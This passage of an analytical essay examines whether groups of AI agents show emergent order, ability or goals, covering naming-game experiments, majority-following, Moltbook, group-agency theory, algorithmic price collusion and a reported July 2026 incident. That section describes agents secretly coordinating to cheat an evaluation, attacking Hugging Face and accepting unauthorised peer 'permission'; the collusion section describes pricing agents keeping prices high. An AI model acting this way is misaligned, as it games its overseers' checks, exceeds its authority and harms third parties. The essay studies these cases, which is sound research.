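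The Fermat runs partly support him. In August the agents needed a platform built for formalising mathematics, but by November a lead agent with an ordinary database could manage 999 helpers. If models keep improving at organising this kind of work, the losses that Ord and Naam measured may shrink, since some come from poor organisation. But people still made several of the most important decisions. OpenAI's researchers decided when to abandon the other Millennium problems and when to share ideas between groups, and the November team started with 59 milestones already chosen.

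## Order that arises without a plan

The teams that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes had a goal from the start. Some researchers instead put agents together without a plan and watch what develops. The agents often begin to conform to one another, which can be mistaken for intelligence.

Order is a pattern across the members of a group. For the group to count as intelligent, the pattern also has to help solve a problem. An audience that drifts into clapping in time has order but hasn't solved a problem. Drivers who all keep to the left also have order, and it helps them avoid collisions. Order can also do harm, as in a traffic jam.

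### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents would settle on a shared convention by themselves. They used a standard experiment called the naming game, usually with 24 agents and ten letters:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets the list of letters, in random order, and a record of its own last five turns.
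3. Both choose a letter at the same time. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they don't, each loses 50.
4. The result goes into both agents' records, and the software picks another pair.

Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a group. Their instructions described a game against a single partner, although the partner kept changing.

At first, a pair has about a one in ten chance of matching. After that, agents mostly copy their partners. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 repeated a letter that had just worked 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Copying alone can't produce a convention, because when a Q-player meets an M-player and each switches to the other's letter, the number of agents using each letter stays the same.

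Longer memories break the tie. An agent that had succeeded with M and then met an agent using Q stayed with M 16% of the time. Agents using an already common letter have more successes, so they are more likely to keep it when they meet a partner using another letter, while that partner usually still switches. Several letters stay about equally popular for a while, and then one takes over. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the 15th round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed in about as many rounds.

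In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agents discovered anything. Language models were trained on text about games like this one, so they may just be reproducing the published result. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

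Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models responded as if they were facing one opponent. Sticking with the first success works for two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. This is a good reply, and the agents' knowledge matters less than it seems anyway, since even drivers who understand traffic jams still cause them.

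The convention also helps somewhat, since pairs that used to match a tenth of the time now almost always match. But the problem exists only because there are many agents, and a designer could easily have solved it by putting one letter in the instructions.

### A preference that appears in the group

In the two-letter version, M won all 40 games with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 36 of 40 with Llama 2, even though either letter would have worked equally well as the convention and agents with empty memories had chosen Q and M about equally often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, M won 26 games to 14, a difference that chance could explain.

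Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the third turn. After two failures, an agent that had just seen its partner choose M switched to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had just seen its partner choose Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents chose M 51% of the time on their first turn, 49% on their second and 56% on their third. M's advantage then grew because agents encountered it more and more often.

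So the group's preference comes from each member's existing habit of reacting differently to M and Q after certain experiences. A test of first choices can't detect that habit because the agents haven't had those experiences yet. Agents get those experiences by interacting, so testing them one at a time predicts the group's behavior poorly.

The bias also affects how easily a convention can be overturned. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement and then added agents that always used the other letter. These are the smallest numbers that converted the rest:

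| Model | Agents in total | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority needed to make up about 25% of the group.

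The follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), tested four models on eleven pairs of words, with 24 agents in each group. Groups running Llama almost always chose the same word from a given pair, while groups running GPT had only mild preferences. NERDS (2026), the Copenhagen research group of one of the authors, explains that interaction can strengthen a preference the agents already have, create one where they had none, or reverse it. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. According to City St George's, the London university where two of the authors work, individual Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay".

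### A thousand agents and two letters

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on an even simpler experiment from *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia. An earlier version of that paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo et al., 2024), gives the details.

Half the agents start with one letter and half with the other. The software picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current letters, and asks it to choose which letter to support. The agent has no memory, gets no reward for agreeing, and has no reason to prefer either letter. The software randomly swaps the two labels during the run to cancel out any bias toward one of them.

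De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by *m*, the number of agents supporting the first letter minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support the first letter, *m* is 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses that letter is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the "majority force", which measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At *β* = 0 it ignores the others and effectively tosses a coin. With a 30–20 split, it joins the majority 55% of the time if *β* is 0.5, 60% if *β* is 1, and 83% if *β* is 4.

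When the value is 1, the agent joins the majority 60% of the time if 60% of the group belongs to it, so a small majority stays the same size on average. Majorities shrink when the value is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

The same formula describes the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet. Each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down and pulls the others into line, while heat shakes them at random. A high *β* corresponds to a low temperature. When the metal is hot, the atoms point both ways in equal numbers, and once it cools past a critical temperature, most of them line up. The formula fitted nine of the ten language models; the exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against small majorities. The comparison lets researchers predict how a group will behave, but it doesn't explain why a language model follows the majority.

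Complete agreement requires more than *β* = 1. Even in a unanimous group, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2*β*). If *β* is 2, this is just under 2%, so the expected number of dissenters is about one among 50 agents and 18 among 1,000. To keep that number below one, *β* must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

With most models, *β* also falls as the group grows, so there is a largest group that can agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to have higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues also had 150 Llama 3 agents make a series of decisions, and split the group after each disagreement. The groups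 got smaller until they could agree.

These models are old now, and the limit may be disappearing. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found no such limit for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He argues that the older models had trouble reading a slight majority off a long list. His evidence is that GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling when he added the totals to the prompt. But GPT-4o could pick out the more common opinion from the list when he asked it only that, so it may have been able to count but didn't do so when asked which side to support.

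No letter in the experiment is a better choice than any other, so agreeing on one shows order but not ability. De Marzo similarly told Öz that a basic ingredient is in place, but that this doesn't mean agents can already work together on complex tasks.

### When following the majority helps

A group that follows its majority will also follow it into a mistake. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real opinions. Agents now had a preference as well as a pull towards the majority, so the formula became

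*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

where *h* is the strength of the preference. If *h* is small and *β* is large, the majority wins even when the agents lean the other way.

One pair of opinions concerned whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 always chose self-identification if they started evenly divided. If 45 of the 50 started out favoring biological sex, almost every group stayed with it. The researchers could also change a group's opinion by adding 35 agents that never changed theirs, and the group kept its new opinion after they removed these agents. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, where the agents' preference was much stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

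The group therefore has a kind of memory, although none of its members remembers anything. Two groups of identical agents can hold opposite opinions because of pressure that ended long ago. This memory is clearly an emergent property, but it only preserves whatever the group last agreed on. These groups have Bloom's conformity enforcers but nothing that generates diversity.

In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) found a case where a similar process is useful. In more than 10,000 communities, agents exchanged messages and revised their opinions on mathematics questions and political statements. Discussion made the communities more accurate at mathematics because agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence on the others. On political statements, which had no correct answer, group opinion often drifted to the right. The gain in mathematical accuracy doesn't show that a community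 could outperform its best member.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

In all these experiments, the software made the agents respond to one another. Agents can ignore each other on Moltbook, a social network where over two million AI agents browse, post, comment and vote on their own. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether a society of this size is collectively intelligent by adding agents that looked like ordinary users but posted problems with known answers.

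The test has three tiers, and each requires the abilities tested in the one below it. For the top tier, joint reasoning, the researchers posted very hard exam questions. For the middle tier, pooling information, they posted primary-school arithmetic problems and put the facts needed to solve each one in separate comments from different agents. In the bottom tier, basic interaction, a post gives a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos, and each agent only has to add the next number.

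| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, correctly answered 15.7% of the exam questions, about a hundred times the society's 0.14%. Almost all of this gap comes from questions that received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions were right three times, GPT-5.2 alone five times and Claude seven times, but these are too few cases to support a firm conclusion. The quality of the comments is better evidence, since about three quarters were superficial or irrelevant and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that gave an answer and showed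 the rest to nine models. Three models did better with these comments, five did worse and one did the same.

Of the 12 comments that tried to solve an arithmetic problem, 11 got it right, so the agents could combine scattered facts when they tried. They rarely tried, because nothing on Moltbook gives an agent a reason to read and build on what another has written. The agents rarely built on ordinary posts either. Popular posts attracted more replies, but hardly any of these replies led to a conversation, and Li and colleagues compare the platform to a bulletin board.

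The test is therefore strong evidence that having many members isn't enough to make a society intelligent, but weaker evidence about what two million agents could do if they tried. A stranger who posted exam questions on a human social network would probably be ignored too, and that wouldn't show that its users couldn't cooperate. Moltbook does have some order, since De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues note that its agents form statistical patterns typical of human social networks, but those patterns evidently don't help the agents count collectively.

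### Intellectual elites

Agents that do share a task can also develop a structure nobody gave them. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. All the agents in a group ran the same model. The researchers recorded more than 1.5 million interactions and counted how often an agent handed part of a task to others, revised a claim, contradicted one, or merged several into one. They then traced how many of these events each original claim set off.

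Most claims set off very few events, but one set off 1,320. The sizes of these chains of events followed a power law, so each doubling in size made a chain rarer by the same factor, nearly five. The law did not hold for the very largest chains, because agents have limited time and memory.

The work was also unevenly divided. In large groups, the most active tenth of participating agents did about 34% of it. These agents can't have been cleverer than the rest, since all the agents were identical, though Venkatesh and Cui call them "intellectual elites". Agents preferred to work on claims that already had a lot of attention, so a claim that attracted a few early responses attracted many more, and the agents involved in it became central. Ants that keep to the first strong trail behave in much the same way.

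It is harder to say whether this concentration helped. Success was highest at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most intense runs failed. Failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than successful ones. Small groups with short chains had about 21 merges for every 100 events that opened up new work, but the largest chains of the 512-agent groups had only 7, because agents kept starting arguments without finishing them. But harder tasks could cause both more activity and more failure, so these figures don't prove that either the elites or the arguments caused the failures.

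An experiment by Venkatesh and Cui gives better evidence. They had the software detect chains in which new branches were forming faster than merges, and make the agents combine what they had before continuing. Success rose in every setting, by between 2% and 12% of its previous level, and rose most on planning tasks where many agents could talk to each other directly. The change also reduced the elites' share of the work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of merging from that of spreading the effort. But concentration isn't always harmful. The hubs in He and colleagues' experiments brought everyone's facts together, which an agent at the centre of an unresolved argument doesn't do.

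### From order to ability

The clearest cases of order without ability are the 1,000 agents choosing between letters and the groups that kept an opinion after the pressure for it ended. Riedl's synergy test is a similar case, because synergy alone didn't predict success. The elites also emerged without a plan, but the smallest group in that study had eight agents, so the study can't show whether any group outperformed a single agent.

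The order that arose in the naming game gave the agents a small ability, since sharing a letter let them match each other. Zou's mathematics communities and He and colleagues' hubs are stronger candidates for emergent ability, because interaction made those groups more accurate on questions with right answers. The agents on Moltbook showed neither order nor emergent ability on the test questions. The few that solved the arithmetic did so individually, and most of the counting never started.

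Order seems to become useful when the better option also attracts more support. In Zou's communities, the agents with the right answer had the most influence, and in a swarm, bees dance longer for a better site. In the naming game and the experiment with 1,000 agents, agents adopt a letter mainly because others already use it, and a wrong answer could spread the same way.

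## Whether a collective can have goals that its members lack

People say that a crowd wants blood or that the markets want lower interest rates, and usually nobody stops to ask who is doing the wanting. With AI collectives it matters, because a developer could check the goals of every agent and still miss one that belongs only to the group. Four different situations can lie behind a remark of this kind:

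- The members share a goal. Eight rowers all want to win, so "the crew wants to win" is just a shorter way of saying that each of them does.
- A designer gives the group a goal. On an assembly line, the worker who fits the door handles need not care about cars, but the factory's owner does.
- The group drifts to an outcome that nobody seeks, as depositors do in a bank run.
- The group pursues an aim of its own, which no member holds and no designer chose.

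To support the strong claim about goals, a group would need an aim of its own, but not the skill to achieve it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates dangerous goals from dangerous capabilities for this reason.

### Group agents

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-known theory of how a group could have aims of its own. They use "agent" for people, animals, organisations and machines. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives List's later version of the definition, in which an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings based on both.

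List and Pettit's simplest example of an agent is a small robot on a table with some cylinders. When its camera shows that a cylinder has fallen over, the robot stands it up again. *Group Agency* requires an agent to intervene in its environment "whenever that environment fails to match a motivating specification" (quoted in *Beyond Personhood*, 2024). The robot meets this requirement even though it isn't thoughtful.

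A company can also pursue goals. Its reports represent how things are, its targets represent how things should be, and when sales fall below the target, its staff try to raise them. List's *Group agency and artificial intelligence* treats companies and AI systems as parallel cases because both are goal-directed and neither is a human being. But the company's targets may just be what its directors want. To show that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', List and Pettit needed a case where the group accepts something that the members don't.

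### A conclusion that every member rejects

Suppose three AI agents run a delivery company and have to decide whether to close its northern depot. They agree that they should close it if three things are true, and otherwise keep it open: the depot loses money, the losses will continue, and the other depots can take over its customers. They judge as follows:

| | Loses money | Losses will continue | Others can take over | Close the depot |
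|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, because it rejects one of the three premises and therefore the conclusion. But a majority accepts each premise, and every agent rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so the majority positions are inconsistent when taken together.

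In the discursive dilemma, a group accepts each premise of an argument by majority vote, but most of its members reject the conclusion. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), the legal version goes back to work by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, and List and Pettit first treated it mathematically in 2002. Three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable, which requires both premises to be true. With only two premises, both can win a majority only if at least one judge accepts both and therefore agrees with the conclusion. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) states the rule for any number of premises. With three or more, every premise can win a majority even if nobody agrees with the conclusion. If 1,000 agents each rejected a different one of 1,000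 premises, every premise would win by 999 votes to 1, and all the agents would reject the conclusion.

A group can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the conclusion, and the depot then stays open. It can also vote on the premises and then work out what follows, which *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) calls the premise-based procedure. In that case the depot closes, even though every agent that voted judged that it should stay open.

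List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgements on connected questions like those about the depot if it must accept any consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes set aside what its members think about a particular question. Pettit takes this as the reason to treat the group as having a mind of its own.

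The unanimous version is probably rare, though. If the three agents answered each premise by tossing a coin, it would occur in 6 of the 512 possible sets of answers, or about 1.2%. The milder conflict, in which at least two agents reject the conclusion, would occur in 42, or about 8%. Copies of one model with the same information would seldom disagree in this pattern. The pattern is more likely when members specialise, for instance if A knows about capacity, B about forecasts and C about accounts, and each sees a problem in its own field that the others miss.

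### What turns a vote into an aim

A single surprising vote doesn't give a group a goal. If the three agents close the depot and never refer to the decision again, the result only reflects the order in which somebody asked the questions. The same agents, with the same opinions, would have reached the opposite result if asked only about the conclusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a group's objectives as depending on those of its members, but here the decision also depends on the rules that connect the members.

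For the decision to be more than an artefact, the group has to go on using it:

1. It keeps a record of the premises it has accepted as well as the conclusion.
2. It applies the record to later decisions. Having accepted that the other depots can take over the customers, it can't refuse to hire drivers there on the grounds that no customers are coming.
3. Its members carry out the conclusion, even though they disagree with it.
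4. It notices when the world no longer fits the record. If the other depots fill up, it looks for another way to serve the customers or reopens the old one.

AI agents may satisfy these conditions more easily than people do. A human manager who disagrees with a decision may resign or delay carrying it out, whereas an agent instructed to follow the shared record will often do so. A database like the one the Fermat team used could hold the record. The conclusion could be a lasting policy, such as shrinking the network until it makes a profit, instead of a single closure.

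Members can manipulate this arrangement because they can predict where their votes will lead. If agent A has the goal of keeping the depot open, it can falsely deny that the depot loses money. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and the depot stays open. So the group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects only if the members report their judgements honestly, or at least don't work out the consequences first.

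### Two ways to look at a group

Even a group that keeps and applies such a record might only seem to have aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them, and that nothing else is required. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, you could in principle predict a chess program's next move by studying its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. On Dennett's view, it doesn't matter whether neurons, circuits or a committee produce the beliefs and desires.

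Individualists reply that the people in a company do all its thinking. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporate intentions always originate in the members. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, he held that the corporation carries out those intentions and also shapes them. Applied to the depot, his argument would mean that no agent intended the closure, but each intended to follow the procedure, and that was enough to close it.

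This explains why the members carry out the decision. It explains less well what they decided, because "follow the procedure" is equally consistent with closing the depot and keeping it open. But someone who knew all nine votes and the procedure could predict the closure without mentioning what the group wanted. An individualist can always add detail about the members until the group's aim is no longer needed to explain the decision. Dennett would answer that the same is true of people, since a complete account of someone's neurons would also make her desires unnecessary for predicting what she does.

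I think Dennett has the stronger argument in that exchange, but his stance needs limits or it will apply to almost anything. A river flows around rocks on its way to the sea, but it never climbs a hill to reach a better route down the other side. A dog that sees food behind a fence will run away from the food to reach the gate. Saying that the dog wants the food lets us predict this detour, while saying that the river wants to reach the sea lets us predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from gravity.

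### Three tests

The dispute suggests three tests for whether an aim belongs to a group. Does the aim persist when new members replace the current ones? When something blocks the group's progress toward the aim, does the group adjust, for example by taking another route? And can we predict the group's behavior better from this aim than from the members' own aims?

None of these is enough alone. A traffic jam has no goal, yet after an hour it may still be there with every car in it new. A church may keep its aims for centuries because it recruits people who share them. A fair replacement test therefore needs newcomers who don't already have the aim and don't acquire it when they join.

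Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the test of prediction into mathematics. They start with a detailed model of the members and a simpler model in which the group is one agent with one goal. The simpler model is valid if, for every relevant change that somebody could make,

outcomes after the change to the members = outcomes after the matching change to the single agent

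with each side giving the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The word "change" matters here. A description that only fits what the group has already done could be a coincidence, but one that predicts how the group would respond to new rewards or obstacles has captured something about how it works.

They also exclude empty descriptions. Any system can be described as an agent that values all outcomes equally, because any behaviour fits that description, so they require an agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances. From this they prove that a group isn't an agent in this sense if every member keeps the same policy regardless of changes to the other members' policies or the rest of the system. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information the group's decision depends on. The result doesn't rule out groups whose members learn or reason about one another.

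A common design in reinforcement learning has a goal that neither of its two members has. An "actor" chooses actions, and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward itself. If the real rewards for two actions are 5 and 8, the actor picks the action worth 8 once the critic has learned to predict them. If somebody then lowers that reward to 2, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to the action worth 5. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair can validly be described as a single agent maximising the reward.

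So a whole can pursue an aim that none of its parts has. But an engineer chose the two parts' goals so that together they would seek the reward, which puts the pair in the same category as the assembly line. The parts are also much simpler than the agents in an AI team, and neither could do the job alone.

In a second example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's satisfaction was

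*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. People gain from some pollution at home and lose from the total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a formula of the same kind.

| How a country decides | Error when each country is one agent | Error when assuming no change |
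|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| The middle vote wins | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.08 | 4.65 |

Saying "this country wants less pollution" made good sense under the first two rules but no sense under the lottery, although the citizens were of the same kind throughout. Whether a group behaves like an agent therefore depends heavily on how it combines its members' wishes. The simulation shows that five simple descriptions can sometimes do nearly as well as a thousand. It doesn't refute the individualist, because the researchers calculated the true outcomes from the citizens' preferences.

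### Prices that nobody agreed on

In most countries it is illegal for competing sellers to agree to keep prices high. In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published a test of whether pricing programs would keep prices high without an agreement. Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each received the previous prices and learned by trial and error which price earned it the most. The programs couldn't send each other messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

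The economists measured the result by how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards what a single monopolist would earn:

profit gain = (actual − competitive) ÷ (monopoly − competitive)

For example, if competition would bring a profit of 10 and a monopoly 20, a profit of 18 is a gain of 80%. The programs typically reached 70% to 90%. With three or four sellers, the gain was smaller but still above 50%.

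When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its price too. Over the next several rounds, both prices climbed back to about their earlier levels. This made price cuts unprofitable, and human cartels hold together for the same reason.

Language models can do this without the long training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices against each other, and the agents also kept prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the instructions affected how high the prices went. Agents with instructions that stressed long-run profit charged more than agents with instructions that also pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. In their written plans, agents mentioned wanting to avoid a price war.

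The pair of programs corrects its course, since it returns to high prices after a disturbance. It also makes a detour, because the punishment temporarily lowers both sellers' profits. Describing the pair as one seller that wants a high total profit predicts its prices better than the textbook theory of competition does.

Each program's own aim also predicts the high prices. A seller that aims to earn as much as possible over time, and expects retaliation for any price cut, will keep its price high even if no seller aims to maximize the group's total. The high prices also did not last in a replacement test. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn reported in 2022 that competition returned when they matched trained programs with partners those programs hadn't trained with. The apparent aim of a cartel was closer to a habit that two particular programs had learned together. Customers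 are harmed under either description, because they pay the same high price.

### Networks that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, described a much larger case in a 2021 essay about a "production web". In his story, companies buy software that advises their managers, and the managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that automate more can trade faster, so they win business from those that hesitate. Eventually, automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mainly with each other, and need people less and less as workers or customers. They keep expanding and use up resources that people need to live. By the time everyone understands this, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them.

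No company in the story set out to harm anyone, and none of them runs the network. Critch compares the network to a process that stays much the same whichever agents carry it out. If one company's owners develop doubts and slow down, a competitor takes its customers. The network passes the replacement test even when the newcomers have scruples, because those who act on their scruples lose their place in it.

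The network may even get around obstacles to its growth. If a government bans one way of expanding, the companies that happen to find another will grow and the rest will shrink. As in Bloom's loop, this happens through selection, so no member needs to look for a way to keep the network growing.

It is harder to say whether growth is the network's own aim. Each company wants to grow, so growth of the whole could just be the sum of many similar ambitions. One test would be a case where growth of the whole conflicts with the companies' own ambitions. Suppose total production would be higher if the companies stopped spending half their income on outbidding each other. A network that aimed at production would find some way to make them stop. Nothing in Critch's story would do that, so I would call the growth a drift sustained by competition rather than the network's goal. The story is also hypothetical,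 and it depends on owners and governments failing to act for a long time.

An automated company would more plausibly have a goal of its own than the network around it, because it has one budget, one set of records and some way of making decisions binding. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that such companies could become group agents, by design or through the market, with beliefs and motives that differ from those of the AI systems inside them. It gives no existing example.

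In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) also worry about drift. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer boats may heed the next warning. Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning the agents one at a time. They argue that making each agent safe isn't enough, because well-behaved agents may not behave well together and some agents will always be badly behaved. They want as much effort to go into the rules and incentives between agents as into the agents themselves.

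The boats show that this can go wrong without a group goal. The harbour has no goal of catching whales, or any other goal. The cause is the reward for ignoring the warning, and a developer who looked for a hidden group mind would miss it. Confiscating the catch takes away that reward, whereas a group with a real goal might look for a way around the confiscation.

### The July 2026 incident

People most often cite a July 2026 case at OpenAI as an example of an AI collective with a will of its own. The company was running tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They used these exchanges to try to cheat the evaluation, which led to an attack by about 700 of them on another company, Hugging Face.

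METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the group organised itself. It began when one agent, stuck on a task that a mistake in the evaluation had made impossible, left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had written more than a thousand messages. The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task and much more computing time left, and the first agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its work.

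The newcomer became the group's main coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. The group also developed words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. These signals didn't always work. One agent invited objections to a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds, heard none and went ahead.

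Some members risked their own tasks for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had little computing time left and urged them to run experiments that might end their own chances of success. One agent that had promised to do this first reasoned, "We should obey collective," then wavered, but seems to have decided to keep its promise.

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For some of the experiments, this is because the agent that ran one would have stopped before the result came in, so only the others could learn from it. Extra time would not solve this problem for a lone agent that had only one run.

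The investigators didn't compare the group with a single agent given the same resources, and they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In the period they studied, the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and much of its effort went into getting past a check that OpenAI had never put in place. The group spread a false belief among its members as efficiently as it spread useful discoveries.

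### Whose aim it was

The most important fact about the collective's goals is that its members already wanted the same thing. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score before they met any other agent. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 members gave for joining the attack. Ninety-seven wanted to learn more about how OpenAI would score their work, or to reach the scoring system itself, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but the labels point to a shared goal even if many are wrong.

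The best evidence that a collective can have goals its members lack is that some members risked their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this, so the hypothesis that the group wanted information predicts what happened better than the members' original tasks do. But these members wrote down their reasons, which included helping the others, so they had adopted the group's aim themselves. Several also believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment called off its own version minutes before the end because it judged the danger to its task too great.

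The group did change what some members were willing to do. Rao, in a newsletter essay labelled as AI-assisted, retells OpenAI's account of an agent that had recognised the attack as unauthorised. When another agent posted permission to proceed, the first agent accepted it and went ahead, although neither had the authority to give permission. A developer who tested the agent alone might never have seen this serious failure, but it was a change in the member's judgement rather than a separate goal of the group.

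The replacement test gives a mixed result. The work continued after a new coordinator took over, but both coordinators had the same task, so the new one already had good reason to continue. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main organisers of the attack, and activity fell sharply. This is weak evidence too, because even a group with a firm aim would do less after losing so many members.

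The cultural psychologist Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe and not a swarm. Members of a swarm, such as a flock of birds, react to their neighbours without a leader or shared plan, while members of a tribe have a common culture. Morris thinks that people developed such a culture in three steps: they imitated their peers, then emulated those with prestige, which made sacrifice for the group possible, and finally preserved what earlier members had built. He finds all three in the incident: shared commands, members that gave up their own chances, and lasting institutions such as a way to prove who had written a message.

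"Tribe" fits the coordinator, the handover and the sacrifices much better than "swarm" does, but it is less convincing as an account of how they arose. The agents had learned from an enormous amount of human writing about teams and organisations, and one researcher told METR that they had also had some training in working with other agents, so they didn't need to develop these behaviours from scratch in five days. The system for proving authorship appeared on the last day METR studied, after one agent had accidentally posted in another's name, and the investigators found only 19 agents that had set up a signature.

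If Morris is right, this also counts against the strong claim, because people in a tribe adopt its aims as their own. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests how that might happen with language models. They can identify with a single run, a persona or a whole family of models, and a conversation can shift them from one to another. Reading the messages may have led agents to see themselves increasingly as parts of a swarm. Researchers could test this hypothesis by showing agents the same facts with and without talk of a "collective" and comparing how often they put the group first.

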